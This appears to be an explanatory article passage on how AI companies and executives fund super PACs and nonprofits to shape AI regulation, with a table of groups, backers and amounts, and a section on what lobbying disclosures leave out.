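The companies and their executives have put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Much of the election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Group | Main backers | Money | What it campaigns for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Over $100 million | Light national rules in place of state laws |
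| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | "Tens of millions" | State candidates who oppose strict AI rules |
| Meta's California committee | Meta | "Tens of millions" | Technology-friendly candidates in California |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $40 million from Anthropic | Government safeguards on AI |

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its organisers modelled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, was also involved, but Brockman's donations are his own, not OpenAI's. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

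Fifteen months after the launch, Brockman and Altman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, which is hard to reconcile with Brockman's earlier position. He may have changed his mind, or he may want strict federal limits and no state ones. His future donations should help show what he wants, because a super PAC that defeats supporters of regulation makes any such limits less likely to pass.

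Meta described its national committee as a response to a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation*. Anthropic announced a second donation of $20 million on 21 July 2026, saying that transparency alone was no longer sufficient. Its two donations total $40 million, more than ten times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

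Most of this money goes to opposing strict rules, which suggests that companies want to avoid regulation much more than they want to use it against competitors. If the industry as a whole saw licensing as a way to keep rivals out, its largest political funds would probably support it. Anthropic is the exception, and its donations could reflect either concern about safety or a hope of gaining from rules that it can meet more easily than others.

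### What the disclosures leave out

Lobbying reports list topics, not positions, so an entry for "AI safety standards" would fit both Anthropic's June framework and its weaker draft bill. Each report also gives one total for all topics, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its $5.99 million went to lobbying on AI.

Federal totals exclude lobbying in the states, where companies have fought over most of the binding rules so far. They also miss some of the most influential conversations, because a chief executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for the company generally doesn't have to register as a lobbyist.

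Super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit such as Public First Action generally doesn't have to. Outsiders know that Anthropic gave it $40 million because the company announced it. Lobbying totals also exclude spending on lawsuits. xAI has challenged several state laws in court, including one in Colorado that it said violated its freedom of speech, and the Justice Department intervened on its side.
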